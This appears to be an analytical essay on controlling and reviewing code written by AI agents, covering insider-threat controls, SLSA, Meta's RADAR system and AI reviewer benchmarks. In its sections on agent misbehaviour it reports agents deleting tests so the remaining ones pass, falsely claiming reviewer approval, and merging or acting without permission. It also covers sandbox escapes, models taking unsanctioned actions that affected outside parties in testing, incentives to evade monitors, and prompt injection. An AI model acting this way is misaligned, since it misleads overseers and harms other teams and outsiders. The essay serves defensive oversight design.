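Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. It also said that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

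Details in Roytburg (2026), *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, complicate the denial but don't refute it. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. Managers may have drafted a sign-off rule and then dropped or narrowed it, which would explain much of the conflict, but this is a guess. The episode is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code caused outages or that Amazon enforced the rule.

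Even so, the rule the newspaper described is worth considering. It would apply only to AI-assisted changes by engineers who aren't senior, which makes sense if the main danger is that inexperienced engineers can't judge the agent's output. But it would take up the time of senior engineers, who have the least to spare. If eight junior engineers each submit three AI-assisted changes a day, and two senior engineers split the reviews at 20 minutes per change, each senior will spend four hours a day signing off and may well start approving changes without checking them properly.

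Such a rule also needs a definition of "AI-assisted". In the incident that Amazon acknowledged, the engineer acted on bad advice from an AI, which a rule about AI-written code would not have covered. The responsible-human principle covers it because the engineer is responsible for the action wherever the idea came from.

Amazon did add a review requirement after an earlier incident, an interruption of about 13 hours in December 2025 to a tool that its cloud customers use to track costs. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool. Its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. As Amazon describes it, this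 safeguard covers engineers' access to systems, so it doesn't require a definition of AI assistance.

### When the submitter hasn't read the code

Critics can object that the colleague view relies on engineers thinking through the code they submit, which often doesn't happen. Engineers who write code by hand have to think about each line at least once, but with an agent they can submit 600 lines after reading only the summary and the test results. Seeing an engineer's name on the code can then lead reviewers to assume it received more care than it did.

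A pull request doesn't record whether its submitter read the code, so it is hard to know how often people submit code they haven't read. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers say their developers are "stretched thin" and that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". The claim comes from a company introducing a product to solve the problem, and it concerns reviewers more than submitters. But the same people usually do both jobs, and an engineer with no time to read a colleague's code carefully may have little time to read an agent's.

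Suppose that a careful reader has a 60% chance of catching a particular serious defect, and that one reader's success doesn't affect another's. (Both assumptions are invented, and the second is optimistic, since people tend to miss the same things.) If the submitter and a colleague both read the code carefully, both miss the defect 16% of the time. If the submitter doesn't read it, the defect gets through 40% of the time. If the colleague also skims, assuming that the submitter was careful, and so has only a 20% chance of catching the defect, it gets through 80% of the time. The colleague's misplaced trust adds 40 percentage points to the chance of missing the defect, compared with 24 from the submitter's failure to read.

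Defenders can reply that accountability gives submitters a reason to read the code they submit. Engineers who repair their own failures at night will soon look more closely. This probably works for faults that appear quickly and that the company can trace to a particular change. It works less well for faults that appear slowly, like the login fault, or for code that is merely hard to maintain, which may cause trouble after the submitter has changed teams. Managers can also weaken the incentive by rewarding engineers for the number of changes they merge.

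A company can test whether submitters have read their code without banning AI-written code. The reviewer can ask the submitter to explain one important choice, as Ghostty's maintainers might, and return the change if the submitter has to ask the agent. The company can also ask submitters to write the description themselves and note which parts they checked by hand and which they left to tests. If nobody has read the error handling, for example, the reviewer then knows to start there. These requests take a few minutes per change, though a determined submitter could have an agent prepare the answers.

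The harder problem is that careful reading limits how much code a company can merge. Anthropic's engineers, for example, can't all have sped up their reading as much as their output has grown. A company in this position can limit its output to what its engineers can read, or it can let them answer for code they haven't read, as managers answer for their staff's work. In the second case, the submitter's name still shows whom to call when something breaks, but it is no longer much evidence that the code is right. The reviewer then has to get that evidence from tests or other readers, and should no longer trust a change more because its submitter has been careful in the past.

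## The view that AI is an insider who needs checks

In computer security, an insider is someone who has, or once had, an organization's permission to use its systems. In *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define an insider threat as the potential for such a person to harm the organization through that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally". They work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which keeps records of more than 3,000 insider incidents.

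A coding agent fits this description well, except that it isn't a person. It programs skillfully, works from a legitimate account, and can often read and change whatever the engineer who started it can. On the insider view, a company can't be sure that the agent will do what its user wants, so it shouldn't let much depend on that. It should limit what any single author can do, however trustworthy the author is. Similarly, a bank can require two officials to sign a large check without accusing either of theft.

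Researchers call this idea AI control when they apply it to models. It means a company sets up checks that would still work even if the model acted against its operators.

### Controls in a software pipeline

US government agencies take many of their security rules from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its controls, separation of duties, is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", as quoted in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. For code, this mainly means that authors can't approve their own changes. In the login example, a contractor who wanted a way back in would need a colleague to miss the flaw or agree to help.

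NIST also wants the staff who control access to be different from the staff who run audits. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who could both issue checks and edit the accounts. He paid himself and changed the payees' names in the records. Similarly, an agent that can merge code shouldn't be able to edit the log of merges.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software on its way from author to user, has a stricter version of two-person approval. Its version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) put out for public comment as a release candidate, added requirements for source code. Under SLSA's *Source*, a project at the highest of four levels needs two "trusted persons", who must be human, to agree to every change to its protected code. The uploader can be one of the two. The approval has to cover the final version, so nobody can add unreviewed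 lines after approval.

This rule closes the gap that the colleague view can leave when an agent opens its own pull request. Neither the agent nor an AI reviewer counts as a trusted person, so two people must still agree to the change. By default, a company that let Claude approve and merge a change alone would not meet the requirement.

SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a project uses, but only if no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code base. A coding agent probably doesn't meet the spirit of this condition, because anyone who writes text that it reads may be able to influence what it does, even if no single person can alter its software.

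Least privilege means giving users only the access that their tasks require. NIST's version, as quoted by STIG Viewer, also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which include coding agents. An agent working on the login page needs the source code and a test database of invented customers, but not real customer records or permission to merge. A related NIST rule, which appears in *Access Control* from FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, requires people with access to security functions to use ordinary accounts for their other work. An administrator who follows this rule will also start coding agents from an ordinary account, so that the agents don't inherit administrator powers.

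But least privilege limits only what the agent does while it works. Once the team merges the login code, it runs with the login system's permissions. An agent that could never open the customer database might still write code that lets a suspended contractor into it, so tests and reviewers have to catch such code.

SLSA also requires records that are hard to falsify. From its second level up, the service that hosts the code must record each change as it happens, including who made it and which controls were in force. SLSA's older requirements apply the same idea to builds, so that users can trace a finished program back to its source. Someone who swaps in different code between review and release therefore leaves a mismatch that others can find. Gardner and colleagues describe insiders who altered change logs to hide their actions or blame someone else. But if an agent works from an engineer's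 account, even a perfect record will list the engineer, so agents need their own accounts.

Activity logs record what the agent did besides writing the diff, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran. An agent can read a file of passwords and then submit a harmless change, and a reviewer who sees only the change won't know the file was read. Logs prevent little by themselves, but they help a company discover misuse and work out how far it went. In the login example, they could show what the contractor read during that month.

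Anthropic applies this thinking to its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull-request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions by models working inside the company. The report also lists sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit which files and networks an agent can reach.

### Why an agent might not do what its user wants

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, examines the incentives when an imperfect monitor penalizes the violations it detects. As an invented example, suppose a completed task earns 10 points. An agent that follows the safety rules completes half its tasks, and one that breaks them completes them all. If the monitor catches one violation in ten and the penalty is 30 points, breaking the rules earns 7 points per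 task on average and following them earns 5. Training would then favor an agent that treats the rules as obstacles.

In this example, doubling the penalty would make following the rules the better choice. Baum accepts that better monitoring can help but doubts that it solves the problem, because further training can also make agents better at avoiding detection. He also argues that an agent may learn to respect safety rules during safety training and still break them at work. Because his argument is about incentives, a company can't use it to estimate how often its agents will behave this way.

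Prompt injection is a different danger because it can affect even an agent with no unwanted goals of its own. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it may confuse the two. An agent fixing a bug might read public bug reports, web pages and the documentation of outside packages, any of which a stranger could have written. If the agent follows an instruction in that text, it is acting for the stranger from the engineer's account.

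Reviewers can't decide once and for all whether a model has good intentions, because a harmless agent may start following an attacker's instructions later the same day after reading a single page. The engineer who started it may not know this has happened, even if they are honest and careful. This is a strong reason to keep passwords and merge rights away from agents that read text from strangers.

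Models differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from tests by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time in a test with 15 attempts, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant.

### How often models misbehave

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its researchers test each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeat each variant five times. They count an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, which deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished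 without reporting it.

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of early December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal's account of the same test gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so a 4% rate doesn't mean that 4% of a company's pull requests involve cheating. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, even though they were among the best at resisting prompt injection, so a company can't pick the most trustworthy model from one score.

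Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside sandboxes. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), researchers gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help complete the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

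O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a way to report weaknesses. At best, these measures made the model reach outside the sandbox 96% less often, which suggests that some of this behavior comes from unclear instructions.

Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, separate from the sandbox test, investigators linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much. Good test results for Mythos 5.2 are therefore a weak basis for relaxing controls.

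The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations outside the test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that the model also tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub. These were hacking exercises, so a company can infer little from the rate about everyday programming. But the project's maintainers faced much the same threat as they would from a hostile human.

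Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A limit that exists only in the instructions is easy to break, even by accident. Gardner and colleagues similarly warn that human staff can easily get around separation of duties if only a written policy enforces it.

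Evidence from everyday programming is closer to what reviewers face. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% included a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In sessions from Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The study doesn't explain the difference, and its results can't be used to rank the models because each worked on different tasks.

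Some agents in these sessions merged pull requests without permission, and some falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A company can prevent unauthorized merges by not giving agents merge access, and can detect false claims of approval by relying on the hosting service's records rather than the agent's summary. Another agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. This is harder to catch because the remaining tests pass, which the reviewer may take as evidence that the code is right. One remedy is to extend separation of duties to tests, so that an agent can't change the tests for its own code unless a person specifically approves those changes.

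A second AI may not be an independent check on the AI that wrote the code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. These agents were doing tasks rather than reviewing code, so the result doesn't show that AI reviewers would approve a cheat. It suggests keeping a reviewing agent away from the writing agent's messages and working notes. People can collude too, but they usually have to arrange it, while these agents only had to see each other's work.

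### The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"

Controls on who may approve a change are of limited use if the approver can't recognize harmful code. In August 2020, two University of Minnesota researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether Linux kernel maintainers could. Under false names, they sent a handful of small patches to maintainers who had not agreed to take part. These "hypocrite commits", as the researchers called them, appeared to fix minor bugs but were meant to introduce more serious ones. Wu and Lu wrote that they would reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, so that it never reached the kernel.

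None of the flawed patches did. One patch that maintainers accepted was a correct fix, because the researchers had misunderstood the code. Accounts differ on whether reviewers caught every planted flaw or only most.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of the research group sent patches that maintainers considered worthless. They suspected the patches were part of the same experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, stopped accepting the university's contributions and proposed reverting about 190 earlier ones. The university suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

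Kernel developers then re-examined 435 patches from people at the university. According to the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later patches had already repaired another 25. So ordinary review had let through 64 faulty patches, about 15% of the total, and the faults appear to have been unintentional.

A handful of patches is too few to estimate how often reviewers catch deliberate flaws. The 64 honest mistakes may be more informative, because if experienced maintainers miss that many accidental faults, a project shouldn't count on them to find faults an author has tried to hide. The affair also shows the limits of records, since maintainers could search for patches from the university's addresses, but the hypocrite commits had come from other accounts under false names.

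### If most of the harm comes from mistakes

A skeptic can object that agents rarely sabotage anything, so a company that guards against treachery is preparing for the wrong problem. User reports partly support this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness (roughly, doing more than the user wanted) and only 0.4% as hidden backdoors. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in about four fifths of the reports. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can't report a backdoor they haven't found, but overeager agents are probably a much more common problem than treacherous ones.

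*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes more serious conduct. It lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list can't show how common such incidents are, but it makes it hard to dismiss them all as slips.

The controls differ in how much they help with honest mistakes:

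| Control | Effect on mistakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage while an agent works | Setting up accounts, and delays when a task needs more access |
| A second person's approval | Catches some faults that the author missed | Reviewers' time on every change |
| New approval after every edit | Catches late errors, but also covers trivial edits | Repeated reviews and waiting |
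| Change history and activity logs | Help the team find and undo a fault | Storage, and time to read them |
| Protection against falsified records | Almost none, since honest authors don't falsify them | Setup and maintenance |
| Separate staff for access and audits | Little | Extra staff |

Least privilege is the easiest check to justify. A rule that stops one team's agent from deleting another team's files works whether the agent is cheating, has misunderstood the request or is following a stranger's instructions, so the company doesn't have to find out which.

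Two-person approval helps with both mistakes and sabotage, but it takes a lot of time. Suppose ten engineers each have agents open 3.5 pull requests a day, the rate Lopopolo's team at OpenAI reached. If two people spend 20 minutes each reviewing each one, the team spends more than 23 hours a day on review, or about two hours and 20 minutes per engineer. Protecting records from falsification does almost nothing about mistakes, but it takes little of anyone's time once the tools are in place. A small company may not be able to have separate staff for access and audits, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that such organizations may not have enough people to divide duties at all.

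## The view that the change matters more than its author

The fourth view starts from what the code does, whereas the outsider, colleague and insider views start from who wrote it. A spelling correction on a help page needs little review even if a stranger's agent made it, and new payment code needs a lot even if the company's best engineer wrote it. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage could spread, "regardless of who wrote the code". He would send changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, VentureBeat, 2026).

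### When a human review is worth its cost

A simple rule makes this view precise. Human review of a change is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, d is the detection rate (the share of such defects that review catches), L is the loss if the defect ships, and c is the cost of the review, mostly the reviewer's time. The left side is the average loss a review prevents.

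The figures in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a reviewer's time costs $120 an hour and that a careful reviewer catches half of all serious defects.

| Change | p | d | L | Average loss prevented | c | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a word on a help page | 0.05% | 50% | $500 | $0.13 | $10 (5 minutes) | No |
| Add an ordinary feature | 3% | 50% | $5,000 | $75 | $40 (20 minutes) | Yes |
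| Change how refunds work | 3% | 50% | $500,000 | $7,500 | $240 (2 hours) | Yes |

The author's identity affects this calculation only through p. A wrong refund costs the same whoever wrote the code. If AI tends to write longer changes, c goes up, but it would go up just as much for an equally long change by a person. If AI-written changes were twice as likely to contain a serious defect, the average losses prevented would double to $0.25, $150 and $15,000, but none of the three decisions would change. In this example, doubling p changes the decision only for features where a defect would cost between about $1,300 and $2,700.

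The detection rate depends heavily on the reviewer. If a tired reviewer spends the same 20 minutes on the feature but catches only one serious defect in ten, the review prevents $15 of loss and costs $40. The refund change is still worth reviewing, but the average loss that gets past the reviewer rises from $7,500 to $13,500. A company might therefore protect its payment code better by asking people to review fewer spelling corrections, if that helps them stay attentive.

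p and L are hard to estimate before anyone has read the change. The login change from earlier adds only a few lines and looks like an ordinary feature, but its L includes whatever a suspended contractor could read in a month. Kerner describes a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

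File type can also be a poor guide to how much review a change needs. Many projects now keep plain-text files that tell coding agents how to work there, and a careless line in one can affect every change an agent makes afterward. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), Yang, He and Zhou examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and found that in more than 70% of them, nobody had raised a substantive point about the instructions. A company that skips review for documentation and classes all text files as documentation would not review these changes.

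The rule also works better for mistakes than for sabotage. An attacker who knows which changes escape human review will try to make a harmful change look like one of them, perhaps by splitting it into several small ones. The p of a category that was safe last year may then be a poor guide to its current risk.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes "risk-adaptive" review, in which the amount of review depends on the risk of the change. A high-risk change might need independent code analysis, tests written by people, approval from the code's owner and a canary (a trial release to a small share of users), while a change to documentation needs far less. A canary reduces L because fewer users meet the defect, though it doesn't help anyone find the defect in the code.

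### How Meta sorts its changes

Meta has applied this view on a very large scale. Over one year, the number of significant lines in each change its engineers merged grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth. Reviewers fell behind, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) that reviews and merges some changes without a human.

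RADAR relies on an older tool, the Diff Risk Score, a language model that Meta trained on past changes to predict whether a new one will cause a production incident. Meta first used it to relax code freezes, when some teams stop merging changes during sensitive periods such as holiday shopping weeks. During one event in 2024, Meta merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have held back, with little effect on the service (Meta, 2025). In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes could catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, though unflagged changes would still cause 40% of incidents.

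A change goes through RADAR in these steps:

1. **Classification.** RADAR records whether a person or a bot wrote the change. It then sorts bot changes by source. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, either by fixed rules or with a language model. Others come from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts that tell Meta's coding agent to do one kind of task, such as removing unused code.
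2. **Eligibility gates.** RADAR sends some changes to human reviewers whatever their score, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Bots must come from an approved source. Human authors need a suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation, and interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.
3. **Risk score.** The change's Diff Risk Score must fall below the limit for its source.
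4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as added tests, or risky ones, such as a possible security flaw. It must have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a human.
5. **Deterministic checks.** The change must also pass automated checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment.
6. **Merge.** An approved bot change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges. A human author whose change passes can merge immediately and have a colleague review it afterward. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

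The usual limits differ widely by source:

| Source | Risk score must be among | AI review of each change | 60-day record required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | No limit | No, because people vet the program itself | No |
| Codemod using a language model | Safest 20% | Yes | No |
| Ordinary runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Runbook on the approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | Yes |
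| Human author | Safest 5% | Yes | No |

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. It must also have merged enough changes to judge its record, with few reverted by engineers and few rejected by human reviewers. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can merge per day, from 10 to 2,000 for those with long safe records, and permanently blocks some that have caused incidents. Parts of the company can set their own limits, and one has in effect switched off the risk-score step for bots and relies on AI review.

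So even Meta considers the author. If two runbooks make identical edits, RADAR will hold back the edit from the one with a history of reverts. It also gives an approved AI source a limit ten times as generous as a human author's. Perhaps this is because a runbook repeats one narrow task, so its past changes are good evidence about the next one, whereas an engineer's changes can range from fixing a typo to redesigning a database. This is consistent with the decision rule if the source's record helps Meta estimate p. CodeRabbit does something similar with people. Most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose that freedom until their record improves.

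The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely an incident is, not how severe it would be. RADAR mostly handles severity through its eligibility gates, which exclude changes to financial reporting code whatever their score. If Meta forgot to list a sensitive part of the code, a change there could pass because similar changes had rarely caused incidents.

### One fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. When Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate reached 60%, and Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety.

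These results don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR selected its changes for low risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without review the safer half of a company's changes would cause one incident per 10,000 changes and the riskier half would cause 100. If an automated reviewer that catches nothing handles the safer half, and people who catch half of the problems handle the riskier half, the rates become 1 and 50. The automatically reviewed changes then have one fiftieth of the incident rate of the others, even though only the human reviewers prevented any incidents.

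The results do support the claim that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents when no human reviews them first. That may be enough for the decision rule, because if p is tiny, a human review isn't worth the time it takes, even if the human would catch more defects than the AI.

Adams and colleagues also had experts examine the incidents, and the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Their judgment is more relevant than the ratio, but they made it in hindsight. Counting incidents and reverts also misses some harm, such as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, or a flaw like the login fault that nobody has noticed yet. A fairer test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare what goes wrong in each group over the following months.

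*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomized trial at Meta covering more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. For a random group of these, Meta added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without dealing with the risk. Authors could override the warning if they gave a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk limit rose by 9.56%, and reviewing time rose by 0.45%.

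That is a good result for very little extra time, and random assignment rules out the selection problem. But the trial measured success with the same risk score that had flagged the changes, so it shows that authors lowered their changes' risk scores, but not how many incidents they prevented.

### Ending routine human review

Some engineers would go much further than Meta. Agarwal and colleagues drew on 3,100 engineering blog posts and Reddit threads about code review and found sharp disagreement over whether human review is still necessary. One example is a 2026 exchange that began on a conference panel between Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity, and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks.

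Houck wants to keep human review and make it more useful. He thinks teams have caused part of their backlog by ignoring advice that long predates AI, such as keeping changes small and explaining them. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. But Houck doesn't think developers can simply review more. He says they would like to spend about 7% of their time on it, or 34 minutes of an eight-hour day.

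Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, shares his worry that teams will stop understanding their own software. She doubts that compulsory pull requests prevent this, and asks why teams wait until the code is finished to teach each other and discuss the design. She wants engineers to work in pairs, design together before instructing an agent, and turn important design constraints into automated tests. People would then review only major changes to the architecture, changes that cross a security boundary or could do widespread damage, and anything the team doesn't feel confident about.

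The decision rule helps show where Houck and Laycock disagree. It counts only defects, so Houck could add a term to the left side for the knowledge a review spreads, which would make more reviews worthwhile. Laycock could reply that the term belongs there only if review is the best way to spread that knowledge, and that pairing spreads it better.

Laycock is probably right that people learn more by working through a problem together than by reading the result. But two engineers who spend three hours on a feature together use three more hours of staff time than one would, while a review takes 20 minutes. A team can also easily drop code review and then never start pairing. And a design session held before the code is written can't catch the mistakes an agent makes later. For the login change, a colleague in the session might well have asked about suspended accounts, but someone or something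 would still have to check that the agent's code refuses them.

StrongDM, a security software company, has adopted a more radical version of this view. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), bans people from writing the code and says it "must not be reviewed by humans" either. People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write code and run it against these until it works. Willison (2026) connects this with the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, named after factories where robots work with the lights off.

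Under the decision rule, security software is a surprising place to start because L is so large. StrongDM's approach makes sense if its scenarios catch almost every serious defect a human reader would have caught. A scenario in which a suspended contractor tries single sign-on would expose the login fault every time, whereas any human reader might miss it. But someone has to think of that scenario, and nobody did in the original example.

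It is also unclear who is responsible for code that nobody has read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. In the survey that Kerner describes, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. This was the most common answer, while 14% chose whoever approved the change.

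### How much AI reviewers catch

In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Whether this is sensible depends first on what share of problems the AI reviewer catches, and estimates of that vary widely.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each with one known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team therefore can't judge an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible. The tools tested in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

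Newer models do much better. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test called CRBugBench from 1,000 bugs in the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only later. The AI reviewers weren't told that there was a bug, and a bug counted as caught if it was among the reviewer's five most serious findings. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, caught 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% in July, at an average cost of $2.97 per change. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

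Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped review before the merge. This is strong evidence for adding an AI reviewer to human review, but weaker evidence for replacing human reviewers with AI. The comparison of 71.9% for AI with 50% for human reviewers doesn't show that AI is better, because the human figure comes from how the researchers chose the bugs.

Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on another 800 bugs from a large company's private code. A reviewer could see only 22.8% of those bugs by reading the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes.

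Under the decision rule, this drop can determine whether a change needs human review. The invented feature has a 3% chance of a serious defect. If an AI reviewer catches 70% of such defects for $3, it is worth running because it prevents $105 of loss on average. Once the team has fixed what it found, the chance of a remaining defect is 0.9%. A human who catches half of what is left would prevent only $22.50 of loss for $40 of time, so the feature no longer needs human review. If the AI reviewer catches only 45%, the human would prevent about $41 of loss, just enough to justify the cost. The refund change needs human review in both cases. A company therefore has to know how well its AI reviewer works on the company's own code, not on public projects.

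AI reviewers also have drawbacks besides their fees. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that they sometimes reject correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues found that projects merged 45.20% of agents' pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.37% of those that only humans had reviewed. The researchers attribute part of the gap to unhelpful comments. But maintainers may have left the least promising pull requests to AI reviewers, and a low merge rate doesn't mean that the AI missed defects.

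A reviewer who can rewrite code can break code that works. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model solve 116 programming problems and another check and correct the solutions without running them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed 3 faulty solutions but broke 13 working ones. The reviewer always had to submit a final program, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. If an AI reviewer can only comment, the author can reject a bad correction.

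### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 30% of serious defects. If their misses are independent, 9% of serious defects get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same defects, 30% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are closer to missing the same defects than to missing them independently, because they share training data and design.

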